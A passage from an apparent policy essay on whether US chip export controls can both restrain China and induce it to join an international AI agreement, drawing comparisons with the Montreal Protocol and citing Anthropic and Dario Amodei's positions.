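| Members buy more, but only for monitored uses | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Export controls weaken the inducement only if they remain after China joins. If Washington promised to lift them, China would have as much to gain by joining as it would have had to lose by staying out before the controls began. But the United States would have to offer chips it has worked to withhold. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In a paper on competition in 2028, Anthropic credits export controls with helping to preserve the democracies' lead in computing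 power. An administration that accepts these arguments will be reluctant to promise China chips, and China will be inclined to doubt any promise it makes.

The controls also differ in purpose. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that met the limits could keep its trade even without joining. Current chip controls depend on which country is buying, so China can't escape them by slowing its own AI development. Anthropic has applied a similar rule to its models since September 2025, refusing them to companies anywhere that are mostly Chinese-owned. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains and denies them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such a coalition could become the core of a wider agreement, as the European Economic Community did, but only if it has terms on which outsiders can join.

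Chip controls therefore cannot easily both restrain China and attract it into a treaty. To slow China and protect America's lead, they have to stay in force whatever China does, but to work as an inducement, they have to end when China accepts limits and inspections. Amodei uses them only for restraint and does not offer to lift them in return for Chinese limits. His plan is to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and the three bills he now supports, which Mowshowitz names as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, are also meant to restrain China.

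Access to foreign chips may also become less valuable over time, because China has a strong incentive to build its own chip industry while it cannot buy freely. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules likewise had less effect on China and India, which made their own CFCs, than on South Korea, which had export customers. A chip ban would most affect countries that import all their chips, which are not the ones most likely to overtake the United States in AI.
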